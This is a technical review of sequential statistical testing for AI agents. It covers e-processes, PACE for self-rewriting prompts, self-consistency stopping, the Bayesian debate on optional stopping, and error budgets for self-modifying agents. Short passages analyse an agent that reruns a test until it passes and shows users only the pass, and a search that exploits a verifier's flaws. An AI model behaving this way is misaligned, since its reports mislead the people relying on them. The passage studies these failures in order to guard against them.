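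The agent tracks the ratio of two probabilities: that of the results so far if the new version's win rate is 75%, divided by that of the same results if its win rate is 50%. Each win multiplies the ratio by 1.5 (0.75/0.5), and each loss multiplies it by 0.5 (0.25/0.5). Let α be the acceptable chance of accepting a useless version and β the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one. The agent accepts the new version when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).

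With α = 5% and β = 20%, these thresholds are 16 and 0.21. The agent accepts after seven straight wins, which bring the ratio to 17.1, and rejects after three straight losses, which bring it to 0.125. On average, the test takes about 17 disagreements if the new version wins 75% of them and about 12 if it wins half. A test with a fixed number of disagreements needs 23 to keep the same 5% limit and have an 80% chance of accepting a version that wins 75% of them.

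The error rates apply only if the true rate is one of the two that the agent named. If the new version wins 60% of disagreements, it is better than the old one but not as good as the agent hoped, so neither error rate applies. The test also has no maximum length. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why clinical trials rarely adopted Wald's test, although factories used it for quality control during the Second World War.

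### Looks planned in advance

Clinical researchers usually look at their data a few times rather than after every patient. A *group-sequential design* fixes the number of looks beforehand and uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would, so that the overall chance of a false positive is 5%.

Pocock uses the same p-value threshold at every look. It is 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five, 0.0106 for ten and 0.0075 for twenty. He illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This would pass an ordinary test but is well above the five-look threshold of 0.0158, so Pocock considers the result interesting but inconclusive.

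O'Brien and Fleming's design is very strict at early looks and close to an ordinary test at the last one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, gives its thresholds for two looks as about 0.005 and 0.048. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol of a trial on when to start dialysis in intensive care, sets thresholds of 0.0015, 0.0181 and 0.0437 for three looks. Pocock's design uses 0.0221 at each of three looks, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to accept a modest effect at the end. The two extra looks raised the number of patients the dialysis trial needed only from 546 to 560, for the same 90% chance of detecting the expected effect.

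An agent could use either design. For example, it could plan five batches of timings and stop under Pocock's rule only if the p-value falls below 0.0158. But if the result after the fifth batch is promising and the agent adds a sixth, the 5% limit no longer holds because the thresholds allowed for only five looks.

### A gambler's wealth

An agent that doesn't know how many times it will check the results can use an e-process. An e-process can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the new version is no better.

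The gambler starts with $1 and can't borrow. Before each item where the versions disagree, the gambler stakes part of this money on the new version. A win earns the amount staked, and a loss forfeits it. If the new version wins at most half the time, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1. This holds even if the gambler uses earlier results to choose the size of each stake, because every bet is still fair at best.

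Choosing when to stop doesn't raise the gambler's expected wealth either. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, which is itself a way of betting, so the expected wealth at the moment of stopping is also at most $1.

Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20, or after N items if that never happens. Let q be the probability of reaching $20. Wealth is never negative, so the expected final wealth is at least 20q. It is also at most 1, so

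20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 5%.

This holds for every N, so it also holds for a gambler who never gives up. The general result is *Ville's inequality*. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The agent can therefore check its wealth as often as it likes and accept the claim once wealth reaches 1/α. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far also gives a p-value that is valid at every check.

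Repeated looks don't inflate the error rate as they did before, because wealth tends to shrink when the hypothesis is true. If the gambler bets half of it every time, a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After many disagreements split evenly between wins and losses, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need an extremely long lucky run to reach $20.

### PACE, a betting test for changes to an agent

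*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied this to agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agent runs the current and proposed versions on the same items and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of it on the proposed version at each remaining item. It accepts the proposed version if its wealth reaches 1/α and rejects it if the items run out first.

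At α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins give 1.5⁷ = 17.1, which isn't enough, but eight give 25.6. Each loss has to be made up with further wins:

| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

The calculation is the same as in the Wald example because staking half the wealth is equivalent to comparing win rates of 75% and 50%. PACE has no lower threshold for rejecting a version early, and its upper threshold is 20 rather than 16. Its 5% limit holds for any version that wins at most half of its disagreements, provided each new item is an independent test of that version. The limit applies to one proposed version, not to a loop that tests a new version each round.

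A stake of one half is a poor choice for detecting small improvements, because wealth grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of disagreements. A version that wins 60% is better, but PACE would accept it less than half the time even with unlimited items. With a stake of one fifth, the agent would eventually accept that version, after about 150 disagreements on average. An agent that doesn't know the win rate can split its initial wealth across several stakes, bet each share separately, and add up the resulting wealth, which is still an e-process.

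In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in an agent's prompt, so that removing it would produce a large gain among many useless edits. Another set had no planted gain, and the agent's answers varied randomly. The agents used Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with 40 items for choosing and 120 separate items for checking. The comparison was with greedy acceptance. Gains are in percentage points on the separate items:

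| Setting and model size | Changes accepted per run, greedy | Changes accepted per run, PACE | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 57 | 57 |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 54 | 74 |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No planted gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No planted gain, 3B | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the planted gain, 30% to 42% of the changes the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement on the separate items, while PACE accepted only the real one. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. Each setting had only three to five runs, and the greedy rule's average for the 3B model varied so much that the 20-point difference may be due to chance.

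These results support testing changes more than they support using e-processes in particular, because a paired test with a fixed number of items kept the planted gain just as well and rejected noise nearly as well.

The planted gain was also unusually easy to detect. When ZayxShawn used a milder handicap worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were false. An 18-point gain on 40 items is about seven more wins than losses, and even seven wins with no losses fall just short of the threshold.

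### The cost in extra samples

The example with win rates of 50% and 75% allows a direct comparison. PACE needs a limit of 35 disagreements to have at least an 80% chance of accepting the better version:

| Test | Most disagreements | Average if the version is better | Average if it is useless | Chance of accepting the better version | Chance of accepting the useless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
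| Fixed size | 23 | 23 | 23 | 80% | 4.7% |
| Wald | No limit | 17 | 12 | 85% | 4.5% |
| PACE, up to 35 | 35 | 21 | 34 | 83% | 3.4% |

PACE's limit is about 50% more disagreements than the fixed-size test uses, but PACE uses slightly fewer on average when the version is better. If it were limited to 23 disagreements, it would have a 61% chance of accepting the better version. When the version is useless, PACE nearly always continues to the limit. The agent can stop sooner by giving up when wealth is low. This can't cause a false acceptance, but the agent may miss some good versions.

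For measurements such as timings, an e-process can average over many possible sizes of improvement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* used one in a simulated school trial of a reading app, checking the results after every 10 pupils in each group, up to 1,000. When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, while the e-process gave one in about 2%. The e-process's rate is below the 5% limit partly because that limit also covers checking after every pupil and monitoring indefinitely.

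The e-process stays this low by demanding stronger evidence at each look. To reach a wealth of 20, the difference between the groups must be between 3.0 and 3.5 standard errors, depending on how many pupils have taken part. An ordinary test requires 1.96. A real effect therefore takes longer to detect. These are the results for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Pupils in each group | Detected by the e-process so far | Detected by a test planned at that size |
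|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 52% |
| 400 | 48% | 81% |

The e-process detected the effect in 92% of trials by the time each group had 1,000 pupils. Tuning it for smaller or larger effects changed this rate to 95% or 89%, respectively, but the detection rate by 200 pupils stayed between 17% and 21%.

An agent that knows roughly how large an improvement to expect, and can commit to a sample size, is better off with a fixed-size test. If it needs to check the results a few times along the way, a group-sequential design requires few extra samples. The e-process requires more, but is worth using when the agent can't predict how long it will keep testing, or when another program may extend the test based on the results.

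### Stopping when repeated answers agree

A language model can answer the same question many times and then give its most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. An agent using this method often stops early if the answers seem to have settled. It is testing the claim that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. Because it checks after every response, it can easily stop when that answer is ahead only by luck.

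Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, offer a test of this claim for an answer that the agent names before it starts. The test has to deal with a further difficulty, which is that the model's true favourite may not have appeared yet. It works as follows:

1. Name the target answer and choose an error limit ε.
2. After each response, update a bet that the target is more frequent than the runner-up. With a stake λ, the target's appearance multiplies wealth by 1 + λ, the runner-up's multiplies it by 1 − λ, and other answers leave it unchanged. The test averages over several values of λ.
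3. Calculate a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on the probability of any answer not yet seen.
4. Stop when wealth reaches 3/ε and the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

Wealth has to reach 3/ε instead of 1/ε because the bet and the two bounds each use a third of the error limit. At ε = 5%, an answer that hasn't appeared in 12 responses could still have a probability of up to 35%. If it still hasn't appeared after 100 responses, that upper bound falls to about 7%.

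The number of responses needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the target's lead, so halving a small lead makes the test about four times as long. The agent can use its first few responses to choose a target, but it must test that target on new responses, not the ones that put it ahead.

Ota and colleagues tested CITE with two open models on competition mathematics, olympiad science and emergency-room decisions. With Qwen3-30B on the emergency-room cases, CITE certified at least 98% of targets after an average of about 12 responses. To measure errors, they made the runner-up answer the target. CITE and the comparison methods certified this wrong answer at most 5.2% of the time, close to the 5% limit. A fixed-size test certified up to 8.7 percentage points more targets than CITE on some problems, which is one drawback of being able to stop at any time.

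Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, removed the need to name a target. They first tried Wald's test on the current leader. The test worked well in practice but lost its guarantee because the agent had to estimate the two hypotheses from the responses it was testing and restart whenever the leader changed.

Their second method, e-RWSC, starts a separate gambler for each answer when it first appears. Each gambler bets that the model gives this answer more than half the time. To keep the total error below α, the j-th answer to appear must reach a wealth threshold of j(j + 1)/α. At α = 10%, the threshold is 20 for the first answer, 60 for the second and 120 for the third. The corresponding error limits are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α.

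A reward model helps decide how much to stake, up to 80% of wealth. A poor reward model slows the test but can't raise the error above α. If the first seven responses are identical, wealth reaches 1.8⁶ = 34 and the agent stops. If the first answer is one that appears in 90% of responses, the test would need about 8 responses with ideal stakes. It would need about 36 if the answer appears in 70% of responses, and about 600 if it appears in 55%.

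Singh and Chowdhury tested the method on 500 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B. With a maximum of 24 responses, e-RWSC used 15.6 on average and got 74.4% of the problems right. ConSol, which is based on Wald's test and lacks this guarantee, used 8.0 and got 75.4% right. With a maximum of 512, e-RWSC used 196 and got 78.0% right, while ConSol used 12 and got 74.8% right. A user who cares mainly about average accuracy from few responses gains little from the guarantee.

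### Why the most frequent answer can be wrong

These tests check how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. CITE limits the chance of certifying an answer that isn't the model's most frequent, and e-RWSC limits the chance of certifying one that the model gives half the time or less. If a model misreads a problem in the same way in 90% of its responses, e-RWSC will certify the wrong answer after about eight responses. More responses would only make the agent more certain that this is the model's usual answer.

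In the experiment with up to 512 responses, e-RWSC certified an answer on 65.2% of the problems. At most 0.4% of its certifications were false, meaning the answer lacked a majority, but 5.5% of the certified answers were incorrect. CITE certified 85.8% of the problems, and 16.3% of those answers were incorrect. e-RWSC tests whether an answer has a majority, which is stricter than CITE's test of whether it is the most frequent, so e-RWSC leaves more of the difficult problems uncertified. The share of e-RWSC's certified answers that were incorrect rose from 0.8% to 5.5% as the maximum number of responses increased from 24 to 512, presumably because the extra responses let it certify harder problems.

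How often answers that agree are also correct depends on the model and the task, so an operator has to measure it on questions with known answers. Agreement is also harder to define for patches than for numbers or multiple-choice answers, because two patches can look different but do the same thing.

### Cutting reasoning short

A model can also waste resources within a single response by reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) divides the reasoning into chunks and makes the model give a provisional answer after each one. The main signal is how many times in a row this answer has stayed the same.

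One e-process accumulates evidence when the signal is above its recent average. If its wealth reaches 1/α, the agent stops and gives the current answer. A second e-process accumulates evidence when the signal falls. If it reaches its threshold first, the agent gives up on the problem or passes it to a fallback.

Here, α limits the chance of stopping to answer when the signal has no tendency to rise above its average. It doesn't limit the chance of a wrong answer, because a model that repeats the same mistake also produces a rising signal. The method needs no labelled examples, but without them it can't estimate how often a stable answer is correct.

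Across 12 combinations of models and mathematics collections, full-length reasoning got 72.6% of answers right. When Lee and colleagues allowed at most half the tokens, the best setting of their method got 57.4%, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking, a rival method that sets its thresholds using 50 labelled examples. When they removed the option to give up, the gap narrowed, with scores of 56.7% and 54.5%. They tried values of α up to 0.95, at which the agent stops as soon as wealth reaches 1.05. At such settings, α mainly controls the tradeoff between accuracy and token use, because a 95% limit on false alarms offers almost no protection.

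*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares the model with a deliberately weakened copy of it. The method adds up how much more probable each word of the response is under the full model than under the weakened one, and stops when an e-process indicates that enough of this difference has accumulated. In the paper's tests, stopping counted as premature if the response was incomplete or its answer differed from the one the model would have given by continuing, so this again measures agreement with the model itself.

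On GSM8K, the method stopped prematurely in 8.3% of cases, within its 10% limit, but only because it deliberately overstated the uncertainty in its estimates. Without that safety margin, the rate was 12.4%, so staying within the limit depends partly on tuning and not only on Ville's inequality. Even after Shihab and colleagues added a simple correctness check, 10.9% of the stopped responses were wrong.

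They also used a checker as the stopping rule, ending each response the first time the checker accepted it. On GSM8K, this raised the share of correct answers from 76.8% to 89.2% and the average number of tokens from 84 to 118. The rule had no formal error limit, but the checker tested the answer itself instead of the model's confidence in it.

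## Whether the reason for stopping changes what the evidence shows

Two agents can run the same test, get the same results and still calculate different p-values, because they had different plans for when to stop. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether this makes sense. Many *Bayesians*, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them as data arrive, think the reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show. If they are right, an agent could test a patch until it was satisfied and then draw its conclusion without correcting for having checked the results many times.

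### Nine heads and three tails

In the standard example, from Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976), someone tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin is biased towards heads.

The p-value depends on which other results the stopping plan allowed. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least as extreme are those with nine or more heads. That covers 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those that take 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, as they do in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, the same nine heads and three tails are significant only under the second plan.

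Now let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. The probability of the observed result is

220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was 12 tosses, and

55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to stop at the third tail.

Statisticians call each of these, read as a function of θ, a *likelihood function*. The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of heads and tails and don't depend on θ, so they cancel when we take the ratio of the likelihoods at two values of θ. Under both plans, the result is 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair coin, and no other value of θ makes it more probable.

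According to the *likelihood principle*, the likelihood function contains all the evidence that the data provide about θ, and two results with proportional likelihood functions are equivalent evidence. Anyone who accepts this must draw the same conclusion about the coin under both plans.

Bayesian calculations follow the principle if the prior doesn't depend on the plan. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds on a hypothesis by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under that hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative. Suppose an agent initially thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or biased towards heads, and that a biased coin's θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The Bayes factor in favour of bias is then 2.7, and the agent should be 73% confident that the coin is biased, whichever plan it followed.

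### Why Bayesians ignore the plan

Edwards, Lindman and Savage made the best-known statement of this view in a 1963 article for psychologists. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, quotes their advice that researchers may collect data until a point has been proven, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". They applied this even when the data were sure to meet the stopping criterion eventually.

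Savage objected to p-values partly because they depend on the experimenter's private intentions. The statistician John Pratt made the same point with a story about an engineer who measures the voltages of some electron tubes, all of which come out between 75 and 99. A statistician analyses the data, then learns that the voltmeter only goes up to 100 and decides that the analysis must be redone. The engineer explains that a second meter, with a higher range, was available for any tube that needed it. This satisfies the statistician, who then learns that the second meter was broken that day and objects again. No tube needed the second meter, so it is hard to see why its condition should matter.

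In 1962, Allan Birnbaum tried to derive the likelihood principle from two milder principles. Under the first, if someone picks one of two experiments at random, only the experiment they ran should matter. Under the second, if a summary of the data keeps everything relevant to θ, two results with the same summary should count as the same evidence. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute whether the derivation works. Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle because it conflicted with limiting the probability of seriously misleading results.

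### Why error statisticians do not

In *Who is allowed to cheat*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2013) replies to Edwards and colleagues that the stopping rule matters because it changes the probability of finding evidence against a true hypothesis. She calls herself an error statistician, meaning that she judges evidence partly by how often the method that produced it would lead to mistakes.

Both sides can prove what they claim. The likelihood functions for the two coin plans are proportional, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 does produce more than 5% false positives. Peter Armitage helped calculate how quickly those errors build up. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a discussion led by Savage, he accepted that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a drawback.

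Bayesians and error statisticians disagree about the purpose of evidence. Bayesians use it to work out what to believe given the data they have, while error statisticians use it to judge whether a method can be trusted, which depends on what the method would have done with other data. An agent's operator may reasonably want both. An operator deciding about one patch wants to know how likely it is to work, but one who runs the agent on 10,000 tasks also needs to know how many bad patches it will accept.

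### Can a Bayesian be sure of getting the desired answer?

A Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule still has some protection against false positives. Suppose the hypothesis under test is *simple*, meaning it gives every result an exact probability, as "the coin is fair" does. The Bayes factor against it then behaves like the wealth of a gambler betting against it, so Ville's inequality applies. If the coin is fair, the chance that this Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the agent checks the results.

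A p-value gives no such protection because the same p-value means different things at different sample sizes. Rouder uses an example in which measurements have a standard deviation of 1. One hypothesis is that their true mean is zero. The other is that it could take a range of values, described by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the average of n measurements is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

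exp(z²n / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

These are its values when the p-value is exactly 0.05, which means that z is 1.96:

| Measurements | Bayes factor in favour of an effect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 |

If an agent needs 10,000 measurements to reach a p-value of 0.05, the data favour "no effect" by about 15 to 1, because a real effect would typically be much larger than the tiny one observed.

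The statistician David Cox was not persuaded by this kind of argument. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he said that the Bayesian approach becomes independent of the sampling rule by "answering a somewhat different question". The Bayes factor compares an effect of zero with a particular spread of other values. If the true effect is tiny but not zero, this comparison can favour zero for a long time. Someone who assumed a narrower spread would get a different answer from the same data.

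Statisticians use the phrase *reasoning to a foregone conclusion* for a test that is certain to end with the desired result. In 1996, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld set out conditions under which this can't happen to a Bayesian. The main idea is that an agent's present belief must equal the average of what it expects to believe later. Suppose it is 50% confident that a patch helps and plans to test until it is 95% confident. If it gets there with probability q, then

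0.95q ≤ 0.5, so q ≤ 53%.

The chance of getting there with a patch that doesn't help is at most 2.6%.

These limits are averages over the agent's own prior, and they can fail badly in a case to which the prior gives zero probability. Suppose the agent is timing a patch, and its prior for the change in speed is a smooth bell curve around zero. This prior gives zero probability to the patch having exactly no effect. If the patch really has no effect and the agent is willing to keep testing forever, the agent is certain to become 97.5% confident at some point that the patch helps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a case with zero prior probability doesn't affect the average. Many edits really do nothing, so an agent that tests its own edits should reserve some prior probability for "no effect".

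Kadane and colleagues also show that the result depends on the prior being a genuine probability distribution. Some popular priors are *improper*, meaning their total is infinite. One example is a prior that treats every real number as equally likely.

### Rouder's defence

Rouder ran a simulation to show that posterior odds keep their meaning when researchers stop whenever they like. A coin flip decided whether there was no effect or an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. He generated ten observations, calculated the odds, and repeated this 20,000 times for each hypothesis. Among the runs with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 really had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The odds were therefore accurate to within the error of the simulation.

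He then let each run continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the run had 25 observations. Many more runs now ended with odds near 10 to 1, but the odds were just as accurate as before. They were also accurate when he stopped runs at the first p-value below 0.05, although this raised the p-value's false-positive rate from 5% to 11.5%.

If a stopping rule depends only on the data, a given set of results leads to the same decision whichever hypothesis is true. So if those results are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, the rule doesn't change that ratio. This doesn't hold if the decision to stop uses information that isn't in the data. For example, if an operator has seen the oracle's verdict and stops the agent when its patch is right, the stop is itself evidence that the patch is right.

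Rouder's result also requires one of the hypotheses to be true. In his example, an analyst considers only effects of +0.2 and −0.2 when the true effect is zero. If the analyst stops on reaching 10-to-1 odds for the positive effect, or after 80 observations, those odds are twice as common as 10-to-1 odds for the negative effect. With unlimited data, the analyst is certain to reach 10-to-1 odds for the positive effect. Rouder replies that when both models are so wrong, posterior odds contain no useful information under any stopping rule. That seems right, but it helps little when an agent doesn't know whether its models are wrong.

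### Priors that nobody believes

Rouder's simulations draw each true effect from the same prior that the analysis uses. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that this is only a meaningful test if the analyst believes the prior. Most priors in practice are partly a matter of convenience. (Their title became milder by publication, as *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020).)

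De Heide and Grünwald give the example of a fertilizer test that uses a *Cauchy distribution*, a common default prior with a high probability of extreme values. If plant heights have a standard deviation of one metre, this prior implies a more than one in twenty chance that the fertilizer makes plants at least six metres taller. When they drew the true effects from this prior, the odds were accurate with or without optional stopping, as Rouder had found. They then fixed the true effect at 30 centimetres, which is quite plausible under the prior. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly inaccurate. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, with a maximum of 25 observations, the odds in runs that stopped early were considerably too high on average.

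Rouder would probably object to this test. He writes that degrees of belief "need not and should not be calibrated relative to some hypothetical truth". That objection is reasonable for someone whose prior really describes their beliefs, because errors at one effect size cancel errors at others. De Heide and Grünwald argue that few people have such a prior, and that optional stopping makes the results more sensitive to the prior's flaws.

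They suggest testing whether someone believes a prior by offering a bet. *Jeffreys' prior* for a coin, another common default, makes θ ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as within 0.01 of one half. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. All the Bayesians they asked were willing to use the prior for testing, but most refused the bet.

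Jeffreys' prior can make a Bayesian analysis depend on the stopping rule, because its formula depends on the plan for collecting data. For the coin with nine heads and three tails, it gives an average estimate for θ of 73% if the plan was 12 tosses and 76% if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Using it this way breaks the likelihood principle. Default priors for regression cause a related problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. If a researcher planned 40 pots of wheat and looks at the results after 23, it isn't clear which prior to use.

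The 5% limit on a Bayes factor of 20 may also hold only on average over a prior if the hypothesis under test contains an unknown quantity, as "both versions succeed equally often" does. De Heide and Grünwald report that the standard Bayesian t-test uses a special prior that keeps the limit for every value of its unknown quantity, the variance, but the default test for comparing two proportions does not keep it. An agent can avoid this problem by counting only the items on which two versions disagree, because the hypothesis "each version wins half of them" contains no unknown quantity.

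### From stopping to selection

A similar argument applies to choosing the best of many candidates. In 1994, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that choosing a candidate because of its results doesn't change what a Bayesian should conclude about it. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes his reason, which is that the conclusion already accounts for all the data.

The proof takes one line. Let D be all the scores from a search and q(i) the true quality of candidate i. If candidate i has the highest score, then

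P(q(i) | D, candidate i won) = P(q(i) | D),

because anyone who knows all the scores already knows who won. Being told adds nothing. This is why shrunken scores need no further correction for selection.

Dawid considered this somewhat paradoxical, because selection does mislead people who take the best score at face value. A Bayesian whose prior treats all levels of quality as equally likely will also take every score at face value, including the winner's. The theorem still applies, so this Bayesian's estimate for the winner is the same as it would have been without selection, but it is much too high. In Dawid's view, a conclusion that is unreasonable for a frequentist is also unreasonable for a Bayesian. The error comes from the prior, not from how the Bayesian updates it.

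The theorem also covers adaptive search, but the prior must allow for patches that the agent has fitted to the tests. An agent whose prior describes only ordinary first attempts would trust later attempts too much, even if it remembered every score.

### What the recipient can't see

The person who receives the agent's result often sees only the winner. Suppose half of all patches are good, and a test run passes a good patch 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, with each run independent. A user sees a patch and the record of one passing run. What this record is worth depends on what the agent left out:

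- If the agent ran the test once on each new patch and discarded every patch that failed, 75% of the patches it shows are good. This is the ordinary Bayesian answer, and the user doesn't need to correct for the discarded patches.
- If the agent kept rerunning the test on the same patch until it passed, every patch would pass eventually. The record then means nothing, and the chance that the patch is good is still 50%.

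*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes work by Mandel and Rinott in which selection affects the Bayesian answer if the unknown quantity stays the same while someone repeats the experiment, but not if a new value is drawn for every experiment.

The agent that reran the test has no such difficulty if it remembers all the runs. If the patch failed four times before it passed, the chance that it is good is about 1 in 800. The agent can ignore its stopping rule because its evidence includes the four failures, but the user, who sees only the pass, has to take the rule into account.

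Knowing how many candidates there were can also change the user's estimate. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the difference between two estimates of the winner's quality, one based only on its score and one that also accounts for that score being the highest. Suppose a user learns that a prompt scored 80%, but doesn't know whether prompts for this task average 70% or 80%. The prompts' true accuracies vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. From the score alone, the user should estimate the prompt's true accuracy at about 79%. If the user then learns that it was the best of 16, the estimate should fall to 75%, because 16 prompts from a group that averages 80% would almost certainly have produced a higher score. The agent saw all 16 scores, so it already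 knew that the average was low.

Records that contain only successes can also mislead the agent. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) points out that a Bayesian does have to correct for selection when estimating an effect's size only from experiments that met the launch criteria. An agent that saves only its accepted candidates, and later uses them to judge how good candidates usually are, would have an overly optimistic prior.

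Even a user who sees all the data may not share the agent's prior. Rouder imagines asking 1,000 coins to land tails, and 527 do. This gives a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of the hypothesis that he has a small influence over coins. Someone who started with even odds should now favour that hypothesis at 4.3 to 1, while someone who started at a million to one against should still be at about 235,000 to one against. They can agree on the Bayes factor because each hypothesis specified a single value. When a hypothesis covers a range of values, the Bayes factor also depends on a prior over that range, so the user would need the data to recalculate it.

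The difference can be serious if the agent reports only its conclusion. Kadane and colleagues consider an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but not the prior. Suppose the agent assumes that every patch changes the speed at least slightly, and tests each one until it is 97.5% confident of an improvement. A colleague thinks half of all patches do nothing, a quarter help and a quarter do harm. With unlimited testing, the agent will eventually announce success for every patch that helps or does nothing. On the colleague's assumptions, at most a third of the announcements are right, although the agent claims 97.5% confidence in each.

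If the agent reports every score, the colleague can apply a different prior. An error statistician would also need to know the stopping rule, because nine heads and three tails alone are not enough to calculate a p-value.

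## Limiting false acceptances across a run of changing candidates

A test such as PACE limits errors on a single candidate, but a search produces a new candidate every round. With 50 useless candidates and an independent 5% chance of accepting each, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 92%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed chance of error among the rounds. To keep the chance of any false acceptance over 50 rounds at or below 5%, the agent can test each candidate with a 0.1% limit on the chance of false acceptance. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The 5% limit holds even when later candidates depend on earlier results, provided that each test's 0.1% limit holds whatever happened before it.

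The evidence needed to accept a new version grows slowly with the number of rounds. If the agent divides a 5% false-acceptance budget equally across 50 rounds, PACE's threshold rises from 20 to 1,000, and a new version needs 18 straight wins instead of 8. With 500 rounds, it needs 23.

An agent that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can give each candidate a smaller share than the last, as e-RWSC does with answers. With e-RWSC's shares, the 50th candidate needs 27 straight wins. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that later candidates may need larger samples or may give inconclusive results more often. The schedule limits false acceptances but does not ensure that the agent accepts good candidates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses shrinking shares to test an agent's edits to itself, and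 acknowledges that such an agent may keep rejecting edits forever.

An agent can give each candidate a larger share of its budget by testing fewer of them. *SGM* (2025) describes a "Statistical Gödel Machine" for agents that modify themselves. The agent can screen candidates on development data without using any of the budget, and uses it only when it submits a candidate for confirmation. If it submits five candidates out of 50, each can have a limit of 1%, and 12 straight wins are enough to accept one.

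Dividing the budget by the number of rounds works when every test uses fresh items. If the agent reuses items, earlier results have given it some information about them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method called REUSE, which divides the budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of decisions. With four candidates per round, an agent that has adopted two candidates before round 10 could have done so in 576 ways. REUSE can count these histories because the agent learns only which candidate it may adopt, not the scores.

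All these methods collect direct evidence about each candidate's true quality. Many agents can't do that, because they get one verifier score per candidate and running the oracle on all 50 would take too many resources. They have to rely on how candidates with similar scores turned out in the past.

### Evidence from labelled past runs

Hegazy and colleagues use a log of past runs in which the oracle labelled every round's candidate as right or wrong. In a new run, the agent has only the verifier's scores. They assume the new run comes from the same source as the logged ones.

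At each round, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the current candidate is wrong. It compares the candidate's score, and possibly a few earlier scores, with those of logged candidates that were wrong at the same round. Suppose that at round 3, 40% of right candidates score above 90, but only 2% of wrong ones do. By round 40, when the search has had time to exploit the verifier's flaws, the figures are 60% and 30%. A score above 90 is then 20 times as common among right candidates as among wrong ones at round 3, but only twice as common at round 40.

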